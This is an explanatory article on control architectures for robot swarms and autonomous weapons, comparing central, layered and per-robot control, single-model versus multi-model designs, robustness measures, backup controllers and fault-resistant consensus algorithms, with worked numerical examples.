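# One AI model or several: control architectures for autonomous weapons and robot swarms

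## What counts as one controller or several

A group of robots needs a way to decide which robot does what. One computer can direct all of them, each robot can decide for itself, or control can run through several levels. In any of these arrangements, one AI model, many copies of it, or several separately trained models may make the decisions. Designers of robots for warehouses, land surveys, and search and rescue face this choice, as do armed forces, several of which are developing groups of drones that can carry weapons. The choice affects how well a group keeps working when parts of it fail and, for military groups, who commands the group and who is responsible for what it does.

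### Swarms, autonomous weapons and human supervision

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate with one another to do a shared task. *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, proposes a similar working definition and notes that no agreed one exists. Many roboticists use the word more narrowly. In *Swarm Performance Indicators*, Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert (2023) reserve it for groups that rely entirely on local sensing and communication, with no central control. The wider definition makes it possible to compare central and dispersed control of the same robots.

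Drone light shows are a borderline case of a swarm. At the 2018 Winter Olympics, an external computer commanded each of 1,218 drones, which made no decisions themselves. According to *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (2025), engineers tend to call such a display a swarm because the coordination succeeds, while biologists and psychologists do not, because they look at how the pattern comes about. Under the wider definition, drones count as a swarm if they adjust to one another at all, directly or through a controller, so drones that only follow fixed flight paths do not count.

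An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets (use force against them) without further human intervention. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the difference from other weapons is that sensor processing triggers the attack instead of human input. The person who switches the weapon on may therefore not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. The exact wording of the definition is still disputed. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft by the United Nations expert group on these weapons, adds identifying a target to the definition, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes similar disagreement in US policy.

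Swarms and autonomous weapons overlap, but neither category contains the other. A group of survey drones is a swarm but not a weapon. An armed drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote pilot chooses every target. A weapon can also be autonomous without using AI or being part of a large group. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, counts Goalkeeper and Phalanx among the early autonomous weapons. Both are older air-defence systems that fire on incoming projectiles.

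People can supervise a machine in two main ways. With a human in the loop, a person must approve an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches and can stop it. A search drone that waits for approval before leaving its assigned area has a human in the loop; one that leaves unless its supervisor calls it back has a human on the loop. The definition above excludes a weapon that waits for approval of each target but includes one that a person only watches. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes the same distinction, calling the first kind "semi-autonomous" and the second "operator-supervised". Both kinds of supervision depend on fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise effectively.

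### Where decisions happen, and how many models make them

A model is one trained set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the system responds to an input. A copy is a running instance of a model. Many robots may each carry a copy, and copies with the same parameters count as one model. In a single-model design, all of a group's decisions come from one model, whether it runs in one place or as many copies. In a multi-model design, they come from two or more separately trained models.

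Asking whether a group runs on "one AI or several" combines two questions. The first is where decisions happen, and the second is how many different models make them.

A central controller is one decision-maker that receives information from all robots and sends each its instructions. A local controller runs on one robot and uses that robot's sensors and messages from nearby robots. In layered control, a higher controller sets tasks and lower controllers carry them out. The top layer is called an orchestrator if it turns a person's stated aim into tasks for a mixed group of machines.

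In *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014), the defence analyst Paul Scharre divided these possibilities more finely, into four patterns of swarm command. He restated them in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015). Twenty drones searching hills for a lost walker can illustrate the four patterns.

- **Central.** Every drone reports to one planner, which tells each drone individually which strip of ground to search next.
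- **Hierarchical.** A planner gives each of four lead drones a valley, and each lead drone divides its valley among four others.
- **By consensus.** The drones exchange messages and settle the matter by a vote or an auction. Each might bid for a strip according to its distance and remaining battery, and the best-placed drone takes it.
- **Emergent.** No drone negotiates. Each reacts to what it observes, perhaps moving away from any neighbour it sees, and the group spreads over the hills as a result.

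The architectures are ordered from most to least centralised, and the need for communication falls in the same order. Scharre expected central and hierarchical planning to reach a good solution sooner but to require sending much more data. Consensus can work over low-bandwidth links, and emergent coordination needs no direct messages. Dispersed groups should react faster to local events and cope better with lost links, but a person would find their particular actions harder to predict. Scharre supported these expectations with examples from ant colonies and military history, but the article reports no trials.

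The four patterns also do not fall neatly on a single scale. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli distinguish how orders reach the robots from how the robots then coordinate. They treat voting and emergence as methods of coordination, and say that either could in theory be used with any architecture. For example, a central planner might assign valleys while the drones in each valley bid for strips. Scharre likewise expected systems to use different patterns for different kinds of decision.

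None of the four patterns requires a particular number of models. The table has one question on each axis, and each pattern appears where it fits most naturally.

| Where decisions happen | Pattern of command | One model | Two or more models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one central controller | Central | A warehouse computer runs one model that routes every robot. | A survey computer runs one model that chooses where the drones fly and another that chooses what they photograph. |
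| In layers | Hierarchical | A model at the base divides up a search area, and copies of it on lead drones plan each part. | A language model at the base turns a request into tasks, and small, separately trained models on the robots carry them out. |
| On each robot | By consensus or emergent | Every search drone carries a copy of the same model and decides from what it senses. | Drones from two makers, each make with its own model, share a search and exchange messages. |

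The easiest combination to overlook is a dispersed swarm in which every robot carries a copy of the same model. Someone watching twenty drones steer themselves may assume there are twenty independent models, when each drone is making its own decisions with a copy of the same one. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe the usual way of programming a swarm as one algorithm that runs separately on each robot. Much of that older software consists of hand-written rules with no trained parameters, but it can be counted the same way, because robots that run the same program share its mistakes.

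Calling a swarm "homogeneous" or "heterogeneous" does not establish how many models control it. Kayser and Pletsch call a swarm homogeneous if its drones are the same type and move in the same domain, and heterogeneous if its units differ in hardware, nature or domain. Both labels describe the vehicles, not the software they run. A ground vehicle and an aircraft could run the same planning model, and two identical aircraft could run different ones.

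"Decentralised" has the same gap. *LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for robots that search for objects and carry them to a collection zone. At three points in the task, each robot queries a large language model through its own client program, using only information available to that robot. The group is decentralised in that sense, but the design works with any language model that returns an answer in the right format, so the clients could all query one model or each a different one. The robots also share notes about places with many objects through a server in the collection zone, so some of the information behind their local decisions is held in one place.

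Each question corresponds to a different way a whole group can fail. A single point of failure is a part whose loss or error disables the whole system, and the clearest example is a central controller with no backup. A common-cause failure happens when several parts fail together because they share a flaw or meet the same condition. Moving from one central model to twenty copies on twenty drones removes the central controller as a single point of failure. But if the model cannot recognise a person under a foil blanket, every drone that flies over the walker will miss them. Kayser and Pletsch describe a third way, in which one drone malfunctions and its error alters the behaviour of the others. This cascade spreads through the connections between robots, so it can occur even when their models have nothing in common.

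A group can move between rows of the table. In *Facultative Swarming*, Zhou and Hunt (2026) propose robots that follow a central plan while communication is good and switch to local coordination when, for example, radio links break or the planner cannot keep up. Robots in one congested corner of a warehouse can switch while the rest stay under the central planner. The robots that switch move to a lower row, but they change column only if their local controllers run a different model from the central planner's.

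### Robustness, fault tolerance and adaptability

Researchers have often credited swarms with these qualities simply because control is dispersed. Milner and colleagues argue that such claims need testing, and they give a formula for each quality that also applies to central control. All the formulas compare performance before and after a disturbance. Let *P*₀ be the performance of *N* working robots, for instance the number of items they deliver in a fixed time, and *P*F the performance after *m* of them fail in one specified way.

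Robustness asks whether the group loses proportionally less performance than it loses robots:

*R* = (*P*F − *P*₀) / *P*₀ + *m* / *N*

A group is robust to that failure if *R* is above zero. If 10% of the robots fail and output drops by 6%, *R* is 0.04.

Fault tolerance asks whether the failed robots do harm by staying where they are. A stalled robot may block a corridor, or it may still relay useful messages. The comparison is therefore with *P*S, the performance of a smaller group from which someone has removed the *m* robots altogether:

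*FT* = (*P*F − *P*S) / *P*₀

A positive value means that the failed robots are still worth having around.

Adaptability concerns change outside the robots, such as a larger site or a different number of objects. If some condition *x* moves from *x*₀ to a new value and performance becomes *P*new, then

*A* = [(*P*new − *P*₀) / *P*₀] / |(*x*new − *x*₀) / *x*₀| + 1

The group counts as adaptable if *A* is above zero, meaning that performance fell by a smaller percentage than the condition changed, or did not fall. A value above 1 means that performance rose.

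Milner and colleagues tried the measures on a simulated warehouse swarm with no map and no central controller. The robots had to deliver requested items in order, and 25 working robots delivered 39 items in 500 seconds. When three of the robots wrongly signalled that they were in the delivery area, the swarm delivered 35. Deliveries fell by 10% with 12% of the robots faulty, so the swarm was robust (*R* = 0.02). But it was not fault tolerant (*FT* = −0.03), because the other 22 robots delivered 36 items when the faulty three were removed. Chance may explain this one-item difference, since the swarm delivered 41 items when only one robot gave the false signal, more than when none did.

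Another fault had an effect too large to dismiss in that way. One robot that could not deliver what it carried left the count at 39, but two cut it to 15, a 62% fall with 8% of the robots faulty (*R* = −0.54). The count fell because no robot could deliver the next item on the list until the previous one had arrived. A robot stuck with the item due next was close to a single point of failure, even though the swarm had no central controller. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it specifies the fault and the number of failed robots.

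The adaptability formula measures sensitivity to a change, so a user who needs at least 20 deliveries should also look at the raw counts. Widening the warehouse from 0.5 to 2 metres cut deliveries from 47 to 8, but the swarm still passed (*A* = 0.72) because the width had grown by 300%. Raising the number of stored items from 60 to 70 cut deliveries only from 44 to 31, yet the swarm failed (*A* = −0.77). *Improved Swarm Engineering* (Harwell and Gini, 2020) divides the terms differently, placing both sensor noise and changes in the number of robots under robustness and treating adaptability as one part of flexibility.

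A design can do well on one measure and badly on another because each measure involves a different disturbance. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe swarms in which every robot holds a library of pre-programmed behaviours. Such a swarm has no single point of failure and should cope well with losses, but it struggles in situations nobody wrote a behaviour for. The foraging controllers that Li and colleagues set out to improve have a similar weakness, because engineers tune them for one team size, arena and layout of objects, and performance drops when those change. A central planner with a view of the whole site might handle a new layout better but stop entirely if its computer fails. If that computer counts as one machine among 25, its loss gives *R* = −1 + 0.04 = −0.96, close to the worst possible score.

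The same formula understates the severity of common-cause failure. If a shared flaw stops all 25 copies of a model at once, output and the number of working robots both fall by 100%, so *R* is zero. That is far better than the score for losing one central computer, although the warehouse has stopped in both cases. The formula measures the damage per failed robot but not how likely robots are to fail together. Comparing single-model and multi-model designs also requires that likelihood, which has to come from tests that expose every copy to the same difficult condition.

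## One central controller for the whole group

The largest groups of drones flying today are centrally controlled. In *Drone swarms*, Vásárhelyi (2026) describes a research team that spent decades on drones that coordinate among themselves, found little demand for them, and ended up developing central control software for drone shows. Vásárhelyi heads a drone-show company and offers no trial data, but the team had expected the opposite outcome. He also reports that the largest military swarms came to use central control. Many shows only replay fixed flight paths, whereas a controller directing a survey or a warehouse has to keep making decisions as conditions change.

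### The planning cycle

Suppose 20 drones are surveying farmland after a flood, and one computer at the base directs them all. The computer repeats six steps:

1. Each drone reports its position, its battery level and what it has photographed.
2. The computer merges the reports into one picture of the site, showing which fields remain and where every drone is.
3. From that picture it computes a joint plan, which assigns fields to drones and gives the drones routes that do not collide.
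4. It sends each drone its own part of the plan.
5. It compares new reports with the plan. One drone may be running late, and another may have found a field under deeper water than expected.
6. If the plan no longer fits, it computes a new one from the updated picture.

*RobotFleet* (Gupta, Asbery and colleagues, 2025) builds this cycle around a large language model. The controller stores its picture of the surroundings as plain sentences, for example that the kitchen has two cups. The language model breaks people's goals into tasks and records which tasks must come first. Either the same model or an optimisation program then assigns the tasks to robots. A robot that fails at a task tries up to three times and then requests a new plan. In a demonstration with two real robots, the one without an arm reported a cup in the living room, and the controller sent the other to fetch it. People operated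 the arm remotely because learned grasping failed too often.

### How one controller computes a joint plan

Classical optimisation turns the assignment of tasks into an equation problem. In the version that Gupta and colleagues use, *x*ᵢⱼ is 1 if task *i* goes to robot *j* and 0 if it does not, and *M* is the largest number of tasks that any robot receives. The program looks for the assignment that makes *M* as small as possible, under two conditions:

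Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every task *i*, and Σᵢ *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *M* for every robot *j*

The first condition gives each task to exactly one robot, and the second spreads the tasks across the robots. If a robot lacks the equipment for a task, the program fixes *x*ᵢⱼ at 0. With 60 fields and 20 identical drones, each drone gets three fields. If 20 of the fields need a thermal camera and only five drones carry one, those five drones take four of these fields each and *M* rises to 4. The program counts tasks and ignores distance, so it could give one drone three fields that are far apart. Adding travel time would fix that but make the problem harder to solve.

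Routes need a separate calculation. *The Cost of Classical Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Combrink, Roselli and Fabian, 2026) explains a standard method, conflict-based search. The planner first gives every robot its shortest route, ignoring the others. If two robots would then occupy the same spot at the same moment, it makes two versions of the plan, each barring a different one of the two robots from that spot at that moment, and reroutes the barred robot. It continues from whichever version has the lowest total travel time. Extra restrictions can never shorten the total travel time, so the first collision-free version it reaches has the lowest possible total.

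A language model can do the whole job less formally. It receives the request, the robots' abilities and the current situation in one prompt, and returns a list of tasks for every robot. The list can seem reasonable and still send two vehicles to the same junction at once. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a separate program that works out the paths and measures the distance between them. If two simulated cars would come within 7 metres of each other, the program sends the place and time of the conflict to the language model, which plans again.

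Given the same information and enough time, one central controller can plan at least as well as 20 separate controllers, because it could issue any set of actions they could settle on. For instance, it could send one drone on a longer route so that three others don't have to wait. The failure analysis in *COHERENT* (2024), which presents a central language-model planner, also found practical problems with giving each robot its own planner and having the planners agree on actions through conversation. The planners misjudged what the other robots could do and treated actions that another robot had only proposed as if they had already happened.

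Vásárhelyi's reasons concern operating the drones more than the quality of the plan. When one program sets every flight path, an operator can repeat a survey exactly, a regulator can test one piece of control logic, and investigators can trace a fault more easily. The drones can also be simple and cheap, because they do not need to make many decisions or communicate with one another.

### Time, delay and an incomplete picture

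In practice the controller has limited time and incomplete information. Finding the best collision-free routes is NP-hard, which means no known method stays fast on every large case. In conflict-based search, each new collision can double the number of versions of the plan to examine. According to Combrink and colleagues, current algorithms find the best routes for the low hundreds of robots, and handle thousands only by accepting routes that may not be the best.

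An optimal plan is optimal only for the simplified map the planner uses. Most planners divide time into equal steps and let robots move only along the lines of a grid. When Combrink and colleagues allowed continuous timing and diagonal moves, total travel time fell by at least 5% on average on narrow maps and 17% on open ones. Making the original grid twice as fine recovered less than 3%, so a faster computer would not have closed the gap.

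Erande and Tiwari (2026), in *TRACS*, saved computation by changing the traffic rules of a simulated warehouse. They made neighbouring aisles one-way in alternate directions, so that robots could not meet head-on. They then planned each robot's route separately and used a scheduler to hold robots back at junctions. Planning for 1,000 robots took 43 seconds, compared with 78 for the fastest rival method that got every robot to its goal. The whole job took about 3% longer than under the best rival plan. With ten minutes to plan, the system handled 5,120 robots. One controller can direct thousands of machines, but this one gave up the search for the best joint plan, which was much of the reason for having one controller.

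Training a model in advance is another way to save time. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) trained one neural network to direct up to eight robot arms sharing 40 tasks. For each tenth of a second of movement, the network sets the speed of every joint, which also determines which arm does each task and in what order. Each step takes about 0.3 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The computation grows with the square of the number of robots, whereas in classical joint planning it grows exponentially. However, training takes several days, and the network is not guaranteed to find a plan if one exists. The team tested eight arms in simulation and four on real hardware.

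Amazon is applying trained models to much larger groups, and has announced that its DeepFleet model will coordinate robots across its warehouses and improve their travel time by 10%. The technical evidence is narrower, because *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, tests how well four designs predict the movements of warehouse robots, not how well they direct them.

Language models can solve some problems that defeat classical search, but they are slow. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved all 96 problems in two sets of planning puzzles, taking about 102 seconds on average, while the better of two classical planners solved 53 within a 300-second limit. The puzzles did not involve real robot teams. A survey drone flying at 10 metres per second covers a kilometre in 102 seconds, so a model that slow could choose the drone's next field but not steer it around a tree. Most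 teams therefore call the model when something goes wrong and use a fast program on each robot to keep it safe in the meantime, as *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) describes.

Communication links also add delay, so the situation may have changed by the time a plan reaches a drone. In the *IndoorR2X* (2026) trials, GPT-4.1 planned for three robots using data from networked devices in the building. As the delay in that data rose from zero to the longest setting, the success rate fell from 92% to 87% and the distance travelled grew from 88 to 101 metres. False reports did more harm than late or missing ones. When a device failed to detect something, the robots travelled further but still finished, whereas a false report about an object's state could make the plan fail with no way to recover.

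A controller also cannot take in everything that 20 cameras record, so each drone sends a summary, and whatever the summary leaves out cannot affect the plan. The form of the summary can also affect the plan. Khatana and colleagues found that their language model kept cars on the road network when they listed which junctions connect, but sometimes sent cars off the map when they gave it raw coordinates.

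*DynaHMRC* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes how one wrong entry in the records of *COHERENT*'s central planner idled a whole team. Three robots had to collect a book, a fork and some soap. By step 9 the planner had recorded toothpaste as a required item. From step 19 to step 26 it kept telling the robots to wait or declaring the job complete, although none of them had found the fork. Time ran out at step 30. Yu and colleagues chose this case to support a rival design, and the planner used GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. Newer models may keep better records. But the robots' own observations could have exposed the mistake, and the planner acted on them too late.

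A central controller can have all the information and still use it poorly. In simulations with five robots and ten goals, Gupta and colleagues found that robots stood idle 90% of the time when a language model planned every goal in a single prompt and also assigned the tasks. Idle time fell to 43% when the model planned each goal separately and an optimisation program assigned the tasks. The simulated tasks all had fixed lengths and never failed, so the gap might differ in practice.

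### Twenty survey robots and one controller

The remaining limit is that the whole group depends on one machine and its communication links. Schildbach (2025), in *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms*, calls this the main drawback of central control, because the controller must be running, be reachable by every robot, and have enough computing power for all of them.

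Suppose the computer that directs the 20 flood-survey drones works 99% of the time, and each drone's radio link works 95% of the time, independently of the others. The average number of drones under direction is

20 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 18.81

That average combines the 99% of the time when the controller directs 19 drones on average with the 1% when it directs none. In a 100-hour survey, that 1% adds up to an hour. The figures don't show whether the hour is one long outage or hundreds of short ones, which matters a great deal for drones in the air.

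If each drone instead has its own controller that works 94.05% of the time, the average is again 18.81. If the controllers fail independently, the chance that all 20 are down at once is 0.0595²⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁵. The central design has one small advantage, which is that all 20 drones are under direction 35% of the time, compared with 29% for independent controllers. But a survey that needs at least 15 working drones would fall short about 1% of the time with the central controller and 0.08% of the time with independent ones.

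The tiny chance of total loss depends entirely on the word "independently". If the 20 controllers are copies of one model, some condition may defeat them all, such as low sun glaring off wet fields. Let *s* be the share of the time in which such a condition stops every copy, and *q* the chance that a given copy is down at any other time for reasons of its own. With *n* robots, the chance of total loss is

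*s* + (1 − *s*) × *q*ⁿ

Adding robots shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. If *s* is 1% and *q* is 5%, the 20 copies behave exactly like the central design:

| Design | Average working | All 20 working | Fewer than 15 working | None working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One central controller | 18.81 | 35% | 1.03% | 1% |
| 20 independent local controllers | 18.81 | 29% | 0.08% | practically never |
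| 20 copies with a shared flaw | 18.81 | 35% | 1.03% | 1% |

The value of 1% for *s* is only an illustration, but even at 0.1% the shared flaw would account for nearly all of the risk of total loss. A central controller running the same model would also have the flaw, and its hardware could fail too. Links can also fail together, for example when a hill stands between the base and half the drones, and then the central design does worse than in the table.

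A group of drones can lose contact with its central controller without losing the drones themselves. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) describes a fallback for robots that must return to recharge. If a robot receives no message from the central node by a deadline, it follows the last route the node approved. Staggered waiting times keep two robots from returning at once. The robots return safely, but the search stops.

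### Backup controllers and replacement leaders

The usual reply to the single-point-of-failure objection is to add a second controller, and Vásárhelyi points out that central designs can have redundancy too. If the survey has a backup that also works 99% of the time and fails independently, both computers are down at once only 0.01% of the time (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). The average rises to almost 19 drones. More backups could not raise it past 19, because each link is still down 5% of the time.

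To take over, the backup needs an up-to-date copy of the main controller's picture of the situation, which usually means receiving every report the main controller does. It also needs a way to detect that the main controller has failed, such as noticing that a regular signal has stopped. A broken radio link stops the signal just as a broken computer does, so the backup may take over while the main controller is still sending orders to some of the drones. One remedy is to let a controller give orders only while it can reach more than half of the group. The backup also needs its own power supply and antenna, or one fault could disable both machines.

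A group can also choose a new leader from among its members. In the system that Yu and colleagues built, each robot describes its abilities and bids for leadership, the robots vote, and the winner proposes how to divide the work. The same procedure could replace a central controller that has stopped responding, so the group would not depend on any one machine. But every candidate then needs enough computing power to plan for the whole group, so the group loses the simple, cheap drones that Vásárhelyi counts among the main benefits of central control. Planning also becomes slower. When Yu and colleagues ran a language model on a computer small enough for a robot to carry, each call took 11 to 13 seconds on average.

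Neither method helps much if the replacement runs the same model. Suppose that half of each controller's 1% downtime comes from conditions the model cannot handle. Both controllers then fail together about 0.5% of the time, fifty times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. An election has the same weakness if every candidate runs the same model, because the winner cannot handle those conditions either.

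Air traffic control has shown how this happens with conventional software. On 28 August 2023, the UK's flight-planning system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Independent reports that the route included the code DVL, which is used for both Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and shut itself down to keep bad data from reaching controllers. The plan then went to the backup system. According to BTW Media, the backup had a separate location, power supply and data feeds, but it ran the same software and stopped within about 20 seconds. Staff had to process plans by hand, and The Stack reports that capacity fell from 800 plans an hour to about 60. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 after its two inertial reference systems, which measured its motion, failed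 simultaneously, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). Those units also had identical hardware and software.

In the UK case, the main system stopped, which triggered the switch to the backup. But a trained model often keeps producing answers in an unfamiliar situation. The planner that mistook toothpaste for a required item kept running, so a backup that takes over only when the planner stops would never have done so. Catching that error requires checking the plan itself, for example by comparing the items collected with the items requested. A second copy of the planner is poorly suited to this because it may make the same mistake.

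## A controller on every robot

A group can also avoid depending on a central planner by giving every robot a local controller. No robot then sees the whole site, so the robots need a procedure for combining their partial views to divide the work or agree on a measurement.

### Reacting to neighbours

The simplest procedure needs no messages between robots. *Using Information Invariants to Compare Swarm Algorithms and General Multi-Robot Algorithms* (Arpino, Morris and colleagues, 2018) describes swarms in which every robot applies the same short rule to what it senses nearby. Under one such rule, called potential fields, each robot calculates a pull towards its goal and a push away from every nearby obstacle and robot, then combines these and moves in the resulting direction. The group can move around a tree without any robot planning to do so, and robots can join or drop out with little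 effect on the rest.

Because potential fields add pushes and pulls together, a robot stops when the push from a wall cancels the pull of a goal behind it. Arpino and colleagues simulated groups of 4, 8 and 16 robots on five maps. With potential fields, even groups of four got stuck on the map with corridors and the one with concave obstacles. Robots that headed straight for the goal and swerved only when something was close made the shortest and fastest trips on empty ground but failed on every map with obstacles. In the only navigation method that worked on all five maps, each robot planned its own path and broadcast it, and the robots passed around a token so that only one could change its path at a time. Delays in passing the token still caused some collisions.

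Messages did not help with every task. Robots that searched on their own covered an area sooner and travelled less than a group whose leader called everyone to the next spot, because the group kept going over the same ground together. The study tested five decentralised methods but no central planner.

### Sharing out tasks by auction

Neighbour rules can spread drones over a flooded plain, but they cannot ensure that each field gets exactly one drone. The drones can do this by holding an auction among themselves, without an auctioneer. Each drone works out how much flying time a field would take and sends that figure to its neighbours as a bid. Every drone keeps a list of the lowest bid it has heard for each field and passes the list on. If the links hold and connect the whole group, the lists soon match, and each drone can see from its list what it has won.

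The result can depend on which field the drones auction first. Suppose drone A is 4 minutes west of field 1 and 5 minutes east of field 2, drone B is 6 minutes east of field 1, and each drone has time for one field. If they auction field 1 first, A wins it with a bid of 4, and B has to fly 15 minutes to field 2. The total flight time is 19 minutes. A central planner would send A to field 2 and B to field 1, for a total of 11. The drones could find the same answer by trading fields afterwards, but that takes more messages.

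DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's research agency, sketches a more ambitious auction in which AI agents also work out what the tasks are. A person gives the mission to whichever agents are within reach. An agent can pass the mission on unchanged, offer to do one part and announce the remainder, or take on all the remaining work. Each offer can carry a cost, and the agents settle on a set of offers together. If an agent fails, the others auction its task again and keep the rest of the plan. DARPA presents this as an illustration and notes that a simple version would need several rounds of messages.

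Auctions rely on accurate bids and working communication links. A drone with a faulty battery gauge might underbid for every field, win too many and finish none. If a hill blocks communication between two halves of the group, each half may send a drone to the same field.

### Agreeing by repeated averaging

Robots often have to agree on a number, such as a heading or the water level in a flooded valley. They can do it by averaging repeatedly. In each round, a robot subtracts its own value from each neighbour's, adds up the differences, and moves its value by a small fraction of that sum:

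*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + ε Σⱼ (*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*))

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the value robot *i* holds in round *t*, the sum runs over its neighbours *j*, and ε is the fraction. For a robot with *d* neighbours, ε must be below 1/*d*, or the robot gives its own value zero or negative weight and may overshoot. If every link works in both directions, each exchange raises one robot's value by as much as it lowers the other's. The group's total therefore stays the same, and in a connected network every robot ends up at the average of the starting values.

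Suppose six survey robots, all in contact with one another, measure the same water level in centimetres above a marker. Five of them read 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14. The sixth has a jammed gauge and always reports 100. Take ε = 0.1. For the robot at 10, the differences are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 90, which add up to 100, so its estimate rises by 10 to 20 in one round. The estimates of the other four working robots rise to between 20.4 and 21.6.

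The jammed robot's value stays at 100, so each round moves the healthy robots' average a tenth of the remaining way to 100. After five rounds their average is 48, and after fifty it is above 99. By the fifth round the healthy robots also differ by only 0.04 centimetres, so their close agreement is not evidence that the value is right. If the sixth robot had misread the level once and then joined in the averaging, the group would have settled at 26.7, which is still wrong but by much less. *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* (LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) points out that one robot can bring all the others to any value by holding its own value constant.

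### Discarding the extreme readings

LeBlanc and colleagues analysed a small change to the rule that prevents this. The designer chooses *F*, the largest number of faulty robots the group should withstand. In each round, a robot discards the *F* highest readings above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. It does the same with the lowest readings below its own, then averages the remaining readings with its own.

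With *F* = 1, the robot at 10 discards the 100, has nothing below it to discard, and moves to 11. The robot at 14 discards the 100 and the 10, and moves to 13.4. The table gives the lowest and highest values among the five healthy robots, with ε = 0.1 throughout.

| Round | Plain averaging | Discarding extremes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 14 | 10 to 14 |
| 1 | 20.0 to 21.6 | 11.0 to 13.4 |
| 5 | 48.0 to 48.1 | 12.3 to 12.6 |
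| 10 | 69.3 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 99.5 | 12.5 |

The healthy robots never leave the range they started in. If a robot keeps a faulty reading higher than its own, it must have discarded another reading at least as high. That other reading came from a healthy robot, because only one robot is faulty. The faulty reading is therefore inside the healthy range, and so is any average that includes it. The argument extends to larger *F* and holds on any network in which no healthy robot has more than *F* faulty neighbours. Tekriwal, Tachna-Fram and colleagues (2022), in *Formally verified asymptotic consensus in robust networks*, checked the argument by computer for fixed networks in which a faulty robot sends every neighbour the same value.

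The robots stay within the range of the healthy readings, but they settle at 12.5 when the average of those five readings is 12. In each round, four of the five healthy robots discard the lowest healthy reading. At the high end they discard the jammed gauge's value instead of the highest healthy reading, which stays in and pulls the result upwards. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) reports that no fault-resistant method can guarantee the true average. A faulty robot with a believable value can also do more damage than one stuck at 100. LeBlanc and colleagues note that in a simulation with 14 participants, a single compromised one could still steer the rest to any value within their starting range.

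The method also discards a correct reading if it is unusual enough. When the water starts to rise, the other gauges discard the reading from the first neighbour to register the change. A correct reading is also discarded when most of the group is wrong. Suppose the robots read the marker with a camera, all six run the same image-recognition model, and low sun makes five of them read 100. The five discard the one correct reading, and the sixth robot's value drifts up to match theirs. Discarding extremes protects against a few separate faults, but a flaw shared by every copy of a model can easily cause more than *F* faults at once.

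### The network that the method needs

Robots that stay in range may still never agree. Suppose the six robots form two trios, and each robot is linked to the other two in its trio and to one robot in the other trio. One trio reads 10, the other reads 14, and nothing is faulty. With *F* = 1, each robot discards its only reading from the other trio as an extreme, so no value ever changes. LeBlanc and colleagues give an eight-robot example of the same problem with *F* = 2. That network is well connected by the usual measure, because splitting it would require losing five robots.

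They therefore defined a stricter measure. Take any two groups of robots that have no member in common, and call a robot well informed if it has at least *F* + 1 neighbours outside its own group. The network is (*F* + 1, *F* + 1)-robust if at least one of these statements is true for every such pair of groups:

- Every robot in the first group is well informed.
- Every robot in the second group is well informed.
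- The two groups together contain at least *F* + 1 well-informed robots.

A well-informed robot can discard *F* outside readings and still have one left to draw it towards the others. If there are *F* + 1 such robots, at least one of them is healthy. LeBlanc and colleagues studied fixed networks with up to *F* faulty robots, each sending the same value to all its neighbours. They proved that the healthy robots are certain to agree if and only if the network meets this condition. The two trios fail it because no robot has two neighbours outside its trio. Six fully linked robots meet it for one or two faulty robots. If a faulty robot can send different values to different neighbours, the condition applies only to the links among the healthy robots, and at least one of any two separate groups of them must contain a well-informed robot.

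Checking an existing network is laborious. Twenty robots can form about 1.7 billion pairs of groups, and LeBlanc and colleagues knew of no efficient way to avoid checking them all. Building a network that is sure to pass is easier. The designer starts with a small group that passes and has each new robot listen to at least 2*F* + 1 of the robots already in the network. For the network to withstand one faulty robot, each new robot must listen to at least three others.

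Robots will keep breaking links as they move, but the network only has to meet the condition at regular enough intervals, not in every round. When LeBlanc and colleagues removed about half the links in nine rounds out of ten, the simulated group still agreed, but more slowly. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) nevertheless warns that such conditions may be hard to satisfy in practice. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) includes them in the planning by placing information-gathering robots where fault-resistant sharing is most likely. The drawback is that robots may have to stay closer together than the survey requires.

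### Training together, acting separately

Engineers write averaging and auction rules by hand, but a local controller can also run a policy, a trained rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. Each separately trained policy counts as one model.

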